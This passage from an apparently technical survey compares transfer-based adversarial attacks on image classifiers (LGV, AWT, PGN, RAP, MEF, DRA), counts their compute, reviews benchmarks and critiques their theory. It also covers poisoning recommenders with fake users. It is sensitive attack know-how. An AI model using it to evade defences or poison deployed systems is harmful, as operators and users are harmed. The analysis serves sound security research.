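Adding random noise takes more computation than it appears to, because the batch-normalisation averages have to be recomputed for each noisy network. For fifty networks, this takes as many forward passes as five runs through the whole training set. LGV avoids this step because its training updates the averages as it goes. Its ten epochs take less than 7.7% of the computation of the original 130-epoch training, and the attacker can start from a network that someone else has trained.

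l-SAM has no such shortcut in *Going Further*, where the surrogates were trained from scratch. On ImageNet that took 90 epochs at double cost, the equivalent of 180 ordinary epochs, or 18 times LGV's extra training. DRA is also expensive. Zhu and colleagues needed eight hours per epoch on a Tesla V100 graphics processor to fine-tune a ResNet-50, or about 160 hours in total. Liu and colleagues cite extra training and specially designed losses as common drawbacks of stronger surrogates.

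Memory is a concern mainly for LGV. At four bytes per weight, 40 copies of a ResNet-50 take up about 4 gigabytes. Saving two copies per epoch instead of four halves the storage and lowers the attack's success only slightly. The averaged network needs no more storage than the original.

The attacker also has to know how to train the network. LGV needs a suitable learning rate, but works across a tenfold range. With l-SAM, the attacker must choose the whole training schedule, and the weight-decay results suggest that matching the target's schedule helps. Both studies gave the attacker the same training data as the target, which is realistic for public ImageNet models but much less realistic for a commercial system with private data. Attack-time methods don't require the attacker to hold the data, but they were also mostly tested with surrogates and targets trained on the same data, so they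 share this limitation.

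## Comparison with input-space flatness, independent tests and cost

DRA and LRS retrain the surrogate so that its loss changes gently as the image changes. An attacker can also leave the surrogate's weights unchanged and search for an adversarial image whose neighbours also have a high loss. This is the main alternative to weight perturbation. Both are meant to produce attacks that survive small changes, but this approach needs no training data.

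### A worst-case perturbation of the image

Qin and colleagues introduced reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) in 2022. Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, write its objective as a max-min problem:

$$\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \ \min_{\|n\|_\infty \le \epsilon_n} L(x' + n, y; w)$$

RAP is the worst-case weight attack with the inner perturbation applied to the image instead of the weights. In each round, it takes several steps from $x'$ towards lower loss, staying within $\epsilon_n$ of $x'$, and then updates $x'$ using the image gradient at the point it reaches. To first order, the worst perturbation $n$ is $-\epsilon_n\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$, which lowers the loss to $L - \epsilon_n\|\nabla_x L\|_1$. RAP therefore penalises steep slopes with respect to the pixels, whereas the weight attack penalises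 them with respect to the weights.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, ran RAP for 400 rounds, adding a ten-step inner search to each round after round 100. They set the search radius $\epsilon_n$ to 16/255, the same as the attack's budget, so the clean image always lies inside the ball that the inner search explores. An exact search would therefore never return a loss above the clean image's, whatever $x'$ the attacker chose. RAP can work at this radius only because ten steps do not find the lowest loss.

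RAP does not help with the four-pixel attack. The surrogate's loss there depends only on the score $w \cdot x'$, and the reverse perturbation raises that score by the same amount at every image, so RAP produces the same image as I-FGSM.

Chen and colleagues argue that the loss's slopes with respect to the image and the weights are related in real networks, and they found a correlation of 0.93 across images between the lengths of the two gradients. This correlation does not show that flattening the loss in one space flattens it in the other, because both gradients contain the error in the predicted probabilities as a factor. That error is large for images the network gets wrong and almost zero for images it classifies confidently. In logistic regression, the image and weight gradients have lengths $\sigma(-s)\|w\|$ and $\sigma(-s)\|x\|$, so they would correlate strongly across images whatever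 the weights were.

### Penalising the slope

Ge and colleagues' own attack, PGN (for "penalizing gradient norm"), puts the slope into the objective directly:

$$\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \Big[ L(x') - \lambda \max_{x'' \in B_\zeta(x')} \|\nabla_x L(x'')\|_2 \Big]$$

Finding the steepest point in the neighbourhood would take too long, so PGN draws random points $x''$ and uses the loss and the slope there. The gradient of the penalty involves the Hessian with respect to the image, multiplied by the downhill direction $u = -\nabla_x L / \|\nabla_x L\|_2$. PGN estimates this product from two gradients a short distance $\alpha$ apart:

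$$\nabla_x^2 L(x'')\, u \approx \frac{\nabla_x L(x'' + \alpha u) - \nabla_x L(x'')}{\alpha}$$

Substituting this into the gradient of $L - \lambda\|\nabla_x L\|_2$ gives the update direction

$$(1 - \delta)\,\nabla_x L(x'') + \delta\,\nabla_x L(x'' + \alpha u), \qquad \delta = \lambda/\alpha$$

With the published setting $\delta = 0.5$, this is the plain average of the gradients at a random point and at a point slightly downhill from it. PGN averages the result over 20 random points each round and passes it to the momentum loop of MI-FGSM.

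The penalty's own contribution is unclear. In a preliminary test with Inception v3 as the surrogate, Ge and colleagues added the gradient-norm penalty at one random point per round, which raised average success on seven targets by 5.3 points for I-FGSM and 7.2 for MI-FGSM. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, which used other surrogates, the complete attack, PGN, outperformed MI-FGSM by a much larger margin. Much of the difference may come from averaging gradients over a wide area, because PGN draws its points up to 48/255 from the image, three times the attack's budget.

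The printed algorithm adds to the doubt because it divides the gradient by its 1-norm, the sum of the absolute values, while the derivation uses the 2-norm. If the algorithm were implemented as printed, the downhill step would move the average pixel value of a 299 × 299 colour image by only about $2 \times 10^{-8}$, so the two gradients would be practically identical and the penalty would disappear. A working implementation presumably divides by the mean absolute value instead.

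### Sampling low points, and deceptive flatness

Qiu and colleagues' attack, neighborhood conditional sampling (NCS), is the first version of what they later called maximin expected flatness (MEF). It looks for regions where the loss is high on average and varies little:

$$\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \ \min_{x''_i \in B_\gamma(x_i)} \big[ E(L) - \lambda\, \sigma(L) \big]$$

The mean $E$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ are taken over 20 points. NCS draws each $x_i$ at random within $2\epsilon$ of the adversarial image, then shifts it by up to $0.15\epsilon$ to a point $x''_i$ where the objective is lower. To find that point without computing another gradient, NCS takes the gradients it computed for the same sample number in the previous two rounds and steps against the sign of their difference. It therefore needs one new gradient per sample, while PGN needs two. Qiu and colleagues report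 better transfer than the best earlier method with half the computation.

The standard deviation probably contributes little to this, because Qiu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to the step size divided by the number of rounds, about 0.0006. In practice, the attack therefore maximises the average loss at points it has moved towards lower loss.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, argue that both RAP and PGN can settle in the wrong place. RAP considers how far the loss falls nearby, and can get stuck if its radius or its steps are too small. PGN considers slopes, and can mistake a small plateau beside a cliff for a flat region, which Zhang and colleagues call deceptive flatness. Their attack penalises a weighted sum of the two measures:

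$$\beta \max_{\|n\| \le \xi} \big[L(x') - L(x' + n)\big] + (1 - \beta)\, \xi \max_{\|n\| \le \xi} \|\nabla_x L(x' + n)\|_2$$

Suppose that, along one direction, the loss is 5 within a distance of 0.1 from the image, falls to 1 between 0.1 and 0.12, and stays at 1 beyond that. If points are drawn at random within 0.2 of the image, 10% land where the loss is falling and 40% land where it is already 1. Checking the loss at these points is therefore more likely to reveal the drop than checking the slope.

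However, if the maxima were exact and the ball used the 2-norm, the first term would add nothing. The loss cannot fall by more than the radius times the steepest slope, so the second term is always at least as large as the first, leaving aside their weights. Deceptive flatness inside the ball would then come from sampling too few points, not from a flaw in PGN's original objective. Zhang and colleagues also make their sampling more varied. They report higher success rates on ImageNet-style images than six earlier attacks, and better results against Baidu's commercial image-recognition service.

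Later refinements have brought smaller gains. Tao, Peng and Wang (2026), in *Prompting Adversarial Transferability via Path Flatness Attack*, sum the loss at five points along the descent path, so that the loss has to stay high along the whole path and not only at its end. Averaged over nine networks, including the surrogate, their attack beat PGN by 1.6 points with Inception v3 as the surrogate, 1.1 with a ResNet-50 and 0.8 with a DenseNet-121. It computes six gradients per sampled point, three times as many as PGN. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* (2025) criticises RAP and PGN for using only first-order information, and bases its objective on the Hessian with respect to the image.

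A neighbourhood that is flat on one network may not be flat on another. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) tested this for attackers with several surrogates. Adversarial examples transferred better when the attack computed a separate reverse perturbation for each surrogate instead of one for all of them together. The paper attributes this to the surrogates' distinct loss surfaces.

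### Counting gradient computations

The published settings make it possible to count the gradients each attack computes for one image.

| Attack | Rounds | Image gradients per round | Weight gradients per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| NCS | 10 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| PGN | 10 | 40 | 0 | 400 |
| AWT | 10 | 40 | 2 | 420 |
| RAP | 400 | 1 for 100 rounds, then 11 | 0 | 3,400 |

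AWT and PGN use similar enough amounts of compute for a fair comparison, although the true gap is wider than 5%. Each of AWT's weight gradients covers two images, the clean one and the adversarial one, and a weight gradient takes more compute than an image gradient. If it takes 50% more, AWT needs about 15% more compute than PGN overall. AWT's weights also differ from image to image, so an attacker cannot run a batch of images through one shared network, as PGN allows.

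AWT computes twice as many gradients as NCS. This matters most with Inception v3 as the surrogate, where AWT led NCS by less than a point on the transformers. AWT also computes 42 times as many gradients as MI-FGSM, so its lead over MI-FGSM does not show that weight tuning is efficient. Running MI-FGSM for 400 rounds would not make the comparison fair, because extra rounds can fit the image more closely to the surrogate. A fair comparison would have to use the extra gradients for something useful, such as sampling.

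The same caution applies to DIM with and without weight tuning. Gubri and colleagues' comparisons are better controlled at attack time because every attack uses one gradient per step. The extended Bayesian attack averages 25 gradients per step, while I-FGSM uses one.

Retraining reduces total computation only for an attacker with many images. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so LGV's ten extra epochs take about 12.8 million gradient computations. After that, a ten-round attack needs 390 fewer gradients per image than PGN, so the attacker must attack about 33,000 images before the savings exceed the training computation. For l-SAM, trained from scratch at the equivalent of 180 epochs, the attacker must attack about 590,000. Most of these experiments attack only one or two thousand images. If someone else has already released the retrained network, the attacker can skip the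 training.

### Why RAP trails momentum in AWT's experiments

RAP needs the most computation of any attack in the table, yet in Chen and colleagues' main results it did worse than MI-FGSM on all 26 pairs of surrogate and target, by 0.7 to 3.2 points. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, it averaged 14.3% on the nine transformer-based targets, compared with 15.2% for MI-FGSM. Chen and colleagues do not comment on this in the main text.

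Their settings may explain this. They give ten rounds for the experiments generally, but list 400 for RAP, with the inner search starting at round 100. If their code also limited RAP to ten rounds, the attack ended before the inner search began. RAP would then have been an ordinary iterative attack with a slightly different step size, which would fit a small and consistent deficit. This is an inference from the settings, but Wang and colleagues' benchmark also suggests a problem with the run, since RAP averaged 53.6% there and MI-FGSM 38.3%. AWT's large lead over RAP should therefore not count as evidence for weight tuning.

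### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues sorted more than a hundred transfer attacks into six categories and ran many of them on the same images with the same perturbation budget. They tested the attacks on the ResNet-50 surrogate, three other convolutional networks, four transformer-based networks and five defences. The defences are an adversarially trained network, randomised smoothing (which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote), and three methods that try to clean the image before classifying it.

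The weight-changing methods in their untargeted tests include AWT, DRA, LGV, Ghost Networks and the original Bayesian attack of Li and colleagues. Most of these attacks ran on top of MI-FGSM. The result tables do not include plain Gaussian weight noise, RaPA, CORTA, BMAT, LRS or l-SAM. The averages below leave out the surrogate, which the published averages include.

| Attack | What it relies on | 3 convolutional | 4 transformer-based | 5 defences |
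|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Momentum | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% |
| RAP | Flat input space | 78.9% | 43.1% | 37.6% |
| PGN | Flat input space | 86.8% | 67.3% | 57.8% |
| MEF | Flat input space | 93.6% | 81.6% | 60.3% |
| LGV | Retrained, varied weights | 91.2% | 44.6% | 44.1% |
| Bayesian attack | Retrained, varied weights | 98.6% | 71.0% | 56.6% |
| AWT | Tuned weights and PGN's sampling | 89.5% | 74.5% | 60.5% |
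| DRA | Retrained weights | 96.5% | 82.0% | 82.3% |

According to the caption for the LGV and Bayesian results, the attacks used four surrogates at once, including the three convolutional networks in the table. That is probably wrong for these two attacks, because both succeeded less often on Inception v3, one of the four, than an ordinary attack on all four networks did. The ordinary attack succeeded 99.5% of the time and LGV only 80.6%. The Bayesian attack's 96.5% is weaker evidence, but in the targeted tests it succeeded on Inception v3 only 39.4% of the time.

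AWT also beat PGN in the independent benchmark, by 7.2 points on the transformers and 2.7 on the convolutional networks, compared with 8.8 and 4.1 in Chen and colleagues' tests from a ResNet-50. Since the two attacks need nearly the same amount of computation, this is the best independent evidence that perturbing the weights improves on input-space sampling alone. But MEF beat AWT on both groups of undefended networks without changing the weights and, at the settings published for its first version, NCS, with half the gradients. MEF also seems to have improved since that version. PGN scored about 50% on ViT in both studies, while NCS scored 49.1% in Chen and colleagues' tests and MEF scored 68.4% in the benchmark.

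The methods that vary the weights did best on the convolutional networks. The Bayesian attack almost always succeeded there and beat MEF, but it fell 10.6 points behind MEF on the transformers. LGV's success rate on the transformers was half its rate on the convolutional networks. Sampling networks near a ResNet-50 seems to prepare an attack better for other convolutional networks than for a different kind of architecture. Ghost Networks, which uses random variation without retraining, did worse still, averaging 43.9% across all the networks, including the surrogate.

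The attacks rank differently depending on the defence, which the average doesn't show. Against a denoiser trained to remove adversarial changes, the Bayesian attack reached 90.8% and PGN 75.2%. Against DiffPure, which adds noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model, PGN reached 44.5%, the Bayesian attack 24.8% and LGV 18.0%. PGN also led against randomised smoothing, by a smaller margin. This is consistent with the idea that input-space flatness protects an attack against changes to the image, while varied weights protect it against changes to the network. On the adversarially trained network, AWT reached 50.5%, a modest gain over I-FGSM's score of about 40%.

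DRA did by far the best against the defences, with 70.8% on the adversarially trained network and 85.7% against randomised smoothing. It changes the weights to reshape how the surrogate responds to images, so its success is not evidence for weight-space flatness over input-space flatness.

Wang and colleagues warn against comparing attacks across their categories, and these eight come from three of them. The comparison is reasonable because the attacks share the same images and targets, but the benchmark doesn't report how much computation they need, though its authors criticise other work for leaving this out. OPS, which combines image transformations with random perturbations, had the highest average of all, 91.2%. Two of the benchmark's authors also co-wrote the PGN paper, although MEF scored higher than PGN in their results.

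### Targeted attacks and harder test conditions

For targeted attacks, Wang and colleagues increased the number of rounds to 300. The Bayesian attack averaged 69.8% on the three convolutional networks and 40.7% on the transformers. SASD-WS, which trains the surrogate with SAM and then scales its weights to imitate an ensemble of pruned networks, averaged 76.0% and 38.0%. Clean feature mixup averaged 54.7% and 42.4%, so both attacks beat it on the convolutional networks but did slightly worse on the transformers. L2T, which learns a combination of image transformations during the attack, beat all three, with 82.8% and 73.7%.

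The defences stopped most of these targeted attacks. The Bayesian attack and SASD-WS each succeeded less than 1% of the time against all five defences except the denoiser. The targeted results do not include PGN, MEF, AWT or LGV, so they do not show whether weight-space or input-space methods are better at forcing a particular wrong label.

A second benchmark, *TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), evaluated attacks that optimise an image on several surrogates and then refine it with a few queries to the target. It covered 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with varied pairings of surrogates and targets, robust targets, and baselines that make no queries. Existing methods failed to generalise to the harder settings, and the queries brought little or no benefit. The abstract mentions no weight-perturbation method, so the findings are only indirect evidence about this family.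 They are still a reason to distrust success rates from a few convenient pairs of networks, such as CORTA's 19.1-point gain when transferring from a ResNet-18 to a Swin-B.

### Outside image classification

Researchers have also perturbed a surrogate's weights to attack recommender systems. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, consider an attacker who registers fake users so that a site recommends certain items to real users. The attacker knows the real users' behaviour but not which recommendation model the site runs. This is a poisoning attack because the fake profiles enter the model's training data, whereas an adversarial example is an input to a model that has already been trained.

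Fake profiles also lose some of their effect when transferred to other models. In a test of an existing attack on film-rating data, profiles optimised against one model raised the target items' hit ratio by 32% on that model, but by only 16% to 22% on three others. The hit ratio measures how often an item appears among a user's top ten recommendations.

Xie and colleagues' method, SharpAP, looks for fake profiles $R$ that work even at the worst nearby weights:

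$$\min_{R} \ \max_{\|v\|_p \le \rho} L_{atk}(\theta^* + v), \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta L_{rec}(\theta; R)$$

Each round trains the surrogate on the real and fake data to obtain $\theta^*$. It then uses SAM's first-order formula to move the weights to the point in the norm ball where the attack works worst, and improves the fake profiles against that model. The attack loss $L_{atk}$ is low when the attack succeeds, so moving the weights uphill on this loss weakens the attack, as the downhill step does in the worst-case attack on images.

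SharpAP reportedly improves transfer on three data sets, but its theoretical argument has a familiar gap. The attack loss on the worst well-trained victim is an upper bound on the average over all such victims, but SharpAP searches for that worst victim only near the surrogate's weights. Two of the three other models use a graph of users and items and the surrogate does not, so no small change in the surrogate's weights would produce either of them.

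The value of weight perturbation for large multimodal models remains an open question. Wang and colleagues' survey of transfer attacks on systems that combine images and text describes data augmentation, momentum, attacks on shared embeddings and joint changes to image and text, but no attack that perturbs the surrogate's weights.

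## Why a flatter loss might make attacks generalise to unseen models

Whether flatness should help an adversarial example transfer depends on how the target model differs from the surrogate. Flatness in weight space should help if the target is the surrogate with slightly different weights, and flatness in input space should help if the two models' losses, as functions of the image, are slightly shifted copies of each other. Several papers derive formal bounds on the target's loss, but each bound contains terms that the attacker cannot measure.

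### The target as a surrogate with different weights

Chen and colleagues base their analysis of AWT on the first idea. The attacker wants a high average loss over every model that might be the target. Chen and colleagues assume that these models share the surrogate's architecture and differ from it only by a weight change $v$, so the aim becomes

$$\max_{x'} \ \mathbb{E}_v\big[L(x', y; w + v)\big]$$

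Their Proposition 1 then moves the problem from weights to images. It claims that for any small $v$ and any image $x$ there is an image change $n$ with

$$\|f_{w+v}(x) - f_w(x + n)\| \le \gamma$$

where $f$ stands for the network's outputs and $\gamma$ shrinks to zero along with $v$. If image changes can imitate weight changes, the attacker can guard against the worst nearby $n$ instead of averaging over $v$. That is RAP's objective.

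In the proof, the outputs vary continuously with the weights, so a small $v$ changes them by at most some small amount $\tau$. The outputs also cannot change too fast with the image, so a short enough $n$ changes them by at most $\tau$, and the two sides of the comparison differ by at most $2\tau$. But leaving the image unchanged, with $n = 0$, gives a smaller bound of $\tau$. The proof therefore shows that small weight changes have small effects, but it doesn't construct an image change that imitates a weight change.

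#### When an image change can match a weight change

For a linear layer with outputs $Wx$, exact imitation means solving

$$W(x + n) = (W + V)x \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad Wn = Vx$$

A solution exists only if the layer can produce $Vx$ from some input. If the layer can produce every output, a solution always exists, and the shortest has length at most $\|Vx\|_2$ divided by the smallest singular value of $W$ (the smallest factor by which the layer stretches any input orthogonal to those it maps to zero).

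Suppose a layer multiplies the first of two pixels by 2 and the second by 0.1. Adding 0.05 to both weights raises the outputs for the image $(1, 1)$ by $(0.05, 0.05)$. Producing the same increase with the original weights requires adding $n = (0.025, 0.5)$ to the image, which changes the second pixel by half its value. If the second pixel's original weight had been zero, no change to the image could have produced the same increase.

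A whole network is easier to match than this suggests, because only the final outputs have to agree. For an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 logits and 150,528 input pixel values, this means solving, to first order, 1,000 equations in 150,528 unknowns. A solution usually exists, but it may not be small.

Matching the target's outputs is still not enough for an attack to succeed. In the four-pixel example, the target differs from the surrogate by $V = (0, 0, 0, -8)$, and at every image some image change $n$ imitates this difference exactly. At the clean image, the fourth pixel is zero, so $n = 0$. At the image that I-FGSM produces, raising every pixel by 0.125 takes the surrogate's score from −1.2 to the target's 0.8. Yet RAP fails on the target. The required $n$ grows as the fourth pixel falls. An attacker could use that dependence to see that the fourth pixel should be left alone, but a fixed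 ball around each image, such as RAP's, discards it.

#### Networks that are far apart

The assumption that $v$ is small is harder to defend. Two networks can be far apart in weight space even when they compute the same function. Suppose a hidden layer has two units with incoming weights $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$. Swapping the units, along with their outgoing weights, leaves every prediction unchanged but moves the incoming weights a distance of 6, which is further than they were from zero. The channels in a 64-channel layer can be ordered in about $10^{89}$ ways, and nothing makes separately trained networks arrive at the same order.

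Networks with different architectures do not share a weight space, so Proposition 1 cannot explain AWT's gains over PGN when attacking transformers with a ResNet-50 surrogate. Chen and colleagues list the shared architecture as a limitation, along with differences in training data and settings, but their abstract presents the analysis as covering different architectures.

### Shifted loss surfaces over images

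Gubri and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the models' losses over images. Any two classifiers that accept the same images have such losses, whatever their weights. Their surrogate-target misalignment hypothesis, which they state as a conjecture, is that the target's loss surface resembles the surrogate's but is shifted. In its simplest form,

$$L_{target}(x) \approx L_{surrogate}(x - s)$$

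for some small shift $s$. The idea comes from the older argument about training, in which the test loss is a shifted copy of the training loss and a wide minimum keeps the two close.

Suppose the surrogate's loss has two peaks within the attacker's budget. The loss is $5 - 50a^2$ near the first and $4 - 2a^2$ near the second, where $a$ is the distance from the peak along one direction. An attack that maximises the surrogate's loss finds the first peak. If the target's loss surface is the same but shifted by 0.3 along that direction, the loss falls to 0.5 at the point the attack found, but only to 3.82 at the broader peak.

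As evidence, Gubri and colleagues plot losses on the plane through a clean image, an adversarial example made with LGV, and one made with the original network. Averaged over 500 test images, the original network's loss has a sharp maximum that attracts the attack, while LGV's has a broad one. The contours of a ResNet-50 target look much like LGV's, but shifted. Gubri and colleagues report the same pattern for other targets.

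The plots are consistent with the hypothesis but test it only weakly. Averaging over 500 images hides curvature specific to individual images, and the plots show only a two-dimensional plane of the 150,528-dimensional input space, chosen to pass through the adversarial examples. Gubri and colleagues consider the assumption most reasonable when the two models have the same architecture or belong to the same family. They also do not expect every kind of flatness to help, since a perfectly flat loss would give the attack no gradient to follow.

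A shift can't describe every difference between a surrogate and its target. In the four-pixel models, the target's loss is the surrogate's loss mirrored in the fourth pixel, and no shift makes the two match. Flatness protects an attack if the target has the same peaks in slightly different places, but much less if the loss rises in different directions on the two models.

### From flat weights to flat images

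If the misalignment hypothesis is right, an attacker needs a loss that is flat in input space. Training methods such as LGV and SAM flatten the loss in weight space, so under this hypothesis they would help only if flatness in weight space is linked to flatness in input space.

For a network whose first layer is fully connected, part of that link is a matter of algebra. Let the layer compute $z = Wx + b$, and let $e = \partial L / \partial z$ be the slope of the loss with respect to its outputs. By the chain rule,

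$$\nabla_W L = e\,x^\top, \qquad \nabla_x L = W^\top e$$

The first gradient has length $\|e\|_2\|x\|_2$. The second has length at most $\|W\|_2\|e\|_2$, where $\|W\|_2$ is the most that $W$ can stretch a vector. Eliminating $e$ gives

$$\|\nabla_x L\|_2 \ \le\ \frac{\|W\|_2}{\|x\|_2}\,\|\nabla_W L\|_F$$

The gradient over all the network's weights is at least as long as the part for $W$, so the inequality also holds for the full weight gradient. A similar bound holds for curvature. If $H_z$ is the Hessian with respect to $z$, the input-space Hessian is $W^\top H_z W$. When the top eigenvalue of $H_z$ is positive, the top eigenvalue of the Hessian for $W$ is $\|x\|_2^2$ times that value. The top eigenvalue in input space is therefore at most $\|W\|_2^2/\|x\|_2^2$ times the one for $W$.

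The multiplier can be large. At the I-FGSM image in the four-pixel example, $\|W\|_2$ is 8 and the image has length 0.26, so the input gradient is 30 times as long as the weight gradient. A small input gradient also doesn't guarantee a small weight gradient. If $W^\top e = 0$, for instance, the input gradient is zero, but the weight gradient can still be large.

#### Why shared weights break the first-layer bound

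The inequality fails for the networks in most of these experiments. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions, and a vision transformer applies the same matrix to every patch, so the weight gradient is a sum over positions whose terms can cancel. Suppose one weight $k$ multiplies two pixels, both with value 1, and the loss has slopes $+1$ and $-1$ with respect to the two outputs. The weight's gradient is $1 - 1 = 0$, but the input gradient is $(k, -k)$.

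A bound survives at the other end of the network, because image classifiers generally finish with a fully connected layer. Let $h$ be the features entering that layer, and let $A_x$ be the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the pixels. The same steps give

$$\|\nabla_x L\|_2 \ \le\ \frac{\|A_x\|_2}{\|h\|_2}\,\|\nabla_w L\|_2$$

But $\|A_x\|_2$ measures how sensitive the network is to its input, which is close to what the attacker wanted to learn from the weights. A surrogate with a smaller weight gradient can still have a steeper loss over images if $A_x$ grows.

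Both inequalities also concern a single image. SAM and LGV flatten the average loss on training images, while the attacker needs flatness at an adversarial example, which the surrogate misclassifies. The worst-case weight step is closer to what the attacker needs, because it penalises the weight gradient at the adversarial image.

#### Proposition 2 and the measured correlation

Chen and colleagues claim a more general link. Their Proposition 2 states that the lengths of the input gradient and the weight gradient are positively correlated. The proof starts from Proposition 1, which it turns into

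$$v^\top \nabla_w L \approx n^\top \nabla_x L$$

and then divides the left side by $\|v\|_2$ and the right side by $\|n\|_2$, as though the two sides would remain equal. They would do so only if $v$ and $n$ had the same length. The proof also says nothing about the angles between the changes and the gradients, which affect both products. And a correlation needs a population of images or models to vary over, which the proposition does not specify.

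The measurements are more useful than the proof. Besides the correlation of 0.93 across images, Chen and colleagues found correlations between 0.82 and 0.98 on six networks, three convolutional and three transformer-based, so the pattern is not limited to one architecture. However, each correlation compares different images on one fixed network, whereas a method that flattens the weights changes the network.

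Suppose two networks are tested on the same three images. On the first, the weight gradients have lengths 1, 2 and 3 and the input gradients have lengths 2, 4 and 6. On the second, the weight gradients have lengths 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and the input gradients have lengths 5, 10 and 15. Within each network, the two sets of lengths are perfectly correlated, but the second network's weight gradients are half as long as the first's and its input gradients are two and a half times as long.

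Chen and colleagues' plots cannot rule this out, because they rescale both gradients to mean zero and standard deviation one, which removes the ratio between them. A better test would compare many surrogates at the same adversarial loss. Gubri and colleagues' plots do compare surrogates, and the one with flatter weights produced broader maxima over images, but LGV's training also changes much else about the network.

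### Bounds on the target's loss

Another approach starts with the target's loss and derives formal bounds on it. According to Chen and colleagues, Yang and colleagues were the first to do this, in 2021, with a lower bound on transferability that depends on how smooth the models are and how similar their gradients are.

A textbook inequality, much simpler than a full theorem about transfer, shows why those two quantities matter. Suppose the attacker takes one step of length $r$ along the surrogate's gradient. Let $g$ be the target's gradient at the starting image, $\theta$ the angle between the two gradients, and $\beta$ the largest curvature of the target's loss, in either direction. Then

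$$L_{target}(x') \ \ge\ L_{target}(x) + r\,\|g\|_2 \cos\theta - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta r^2$$

The guaranteed loss on the target is higher when the surrogate's and target's gradients are similar and lower when the target's loss is sharply curved, and the attacker controls neither. The surrogate's smoothness does not appear in this guarantee, so anyone who smooths the surrogate has to argue separately that this brings its gradient closer to the target's.

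The guarantee can also be too weak to be useful. In the four-pixel example, $\cos\theta$ is 0.5 and the attack's total step has length 0.5, which adds 0.11. But the logistic loss can have a curvature of up to 16, so the last term subtracts 2. The inequality therefore guarantees only a loss above −1.83, while the actual loss is 0.37 and the logistic loss is never negative.

#### The common weakness attack

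Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-Based Adversarial Attacks*, a different group from the one behind AWT, work with an attacker who has several surrogates. They write the attack as a minimisation, so a low value $\ell$ means that it succeeds. For each possible target $i$, let $p_i$ be the local optimum nearest to the adversarial image $x'$, and let $H_i$ be the Hessian with respect to the image at $p_i$. Expanding around $p_i$ gives an average of

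$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell_i(p_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x' - p_i)^\top H_i\,(x' - p_i)\Big]$$

A good image is therefore one for which the second term is small. To split that term, they assume that the covariance between $\|H_i\|_F$ and $\|x' - p_i\|_2$ is zero, and conclude that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x' - p_i)^\top H_i\,(x' - p_i)\big] \ \le\ \mathbb{E}\|H_i\|_F \cdot \mathbb{E}\|x' - p_i\|_2^2$$

They call an image a common weakness of the models if the loss is flat around it and it lies close to each model's own optimum.

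The stated assumption is slightly too weak. The right side contains the squared distance, and curvature can have zero covariance with distance but nonzero covariance with its square. For example, if the distances are 1, 2 and 3 with equal probability and the matching curvatures are 2, 0 and 2, the covariance is zero, but the left side is 6.67 and the right side is 6.22. Full independence, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues also consider reasonable, would make the argument valid, but it is a strong assumption. Both averages are also over unseen targets, so the attacker has to estimate them from a few surrogates.

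A second theorem is supposed to make the distances manageable. For $n$ surrogates with gradients $g_i$ at $x'$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|x' - p_i\|_2^2 \ \le\ -\frac{2M}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j<i} g_i^\top g_j, \qquad M = \max_i \|H_i^{-1}\|_F^2$$

As written, this cannot hold at every image. The left side is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative, but the right side is negative if all the gradients point the same way. It makes sense where the surrogates' gradients sum to zero, as they do at an interior optimum of the combined loss.

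The constant $M$ grows as the loss gets flatter. It contains the inverse of the Hessian, so dividing every curvature by 10 multiplies $M$ by 100. In one dimension, the gradient is the curvature times the distance to the optimum, so for a given gradient, the attack ends further from the optimum on a flatter surface. Improving one of the two properties of a common weakness can therefore worsen the other. This conflict does not appear in the first theorem, which treats the two properties as unrelated.

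The attack does not depend on these details. One part moves the image slightly in the direction that weakens the attack on all the surrogates together, then takes the attack step from there. The other part steps along each surrogate's gradient in turn, which favours directions on which the surrogates agree. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 31 target models and report that, against state-of-the-art defences, it beat a momentum attack on the surrogates' averaged logits by 30%. Their ablations show that the method both flattens the loss and makes the surrogates' gradients more similar, so its success is evidence for the two properties together, not for flatness alone.

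#### Equivalences between attacks

Some proofs in this literature concern the relation between attacks and give no bound on the target. Qiu and colleagues prove that NCS reduces to RAP or PGN under certain conditions. The PGN case is easy to follow. If the attack samples images uniformly within a small distance $\xi$ of $x'$ in every pixel, the standard deviation of the loss is approximately

$$\sigma(L) \approx \frac{\xi}{\sqrt{3}}\,\|\nabla_x L\|_2$$

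so penalising the spread of the loss amounts to penalising its slope. For the claim that flat regions transfer better, Qiu and colleagues rely on observation. The target appears nowhere in their equivalence theorems.

#### A bound that includes the difference between models

*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) puts the target into the bound explicitly. It treats the surrogates as independent draws from one distribution of models, $P_S$, and the target as a draw from another, $P_T$. Write $R_S$ and $R_T$ for the attack's average failure over the two distributions and $\hat{R}_S$ for its average failure on the $K$ surrogates that the attacker actually has. With probability $1 - \delta$ over the choice of surrogates,

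$$R_T(x') \ \le\ \max_{\|n\|_2 \le \rho} \hat{R}_S(x' + n) + \frac{1}{c_1} D(P_T \| P_S) + c_2 r + \varepsilon_K$$

The first term is the worst failure in a ball around the image, so it is small only if the attack works throughout the ball. $D$ measures how differently the two distributions respond to images that already fool the surrogates, meaning those with $R_S \le r$. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ have to satisfy a condition that depends on the type of $D$. The last term allows for the limited number of surrogates:

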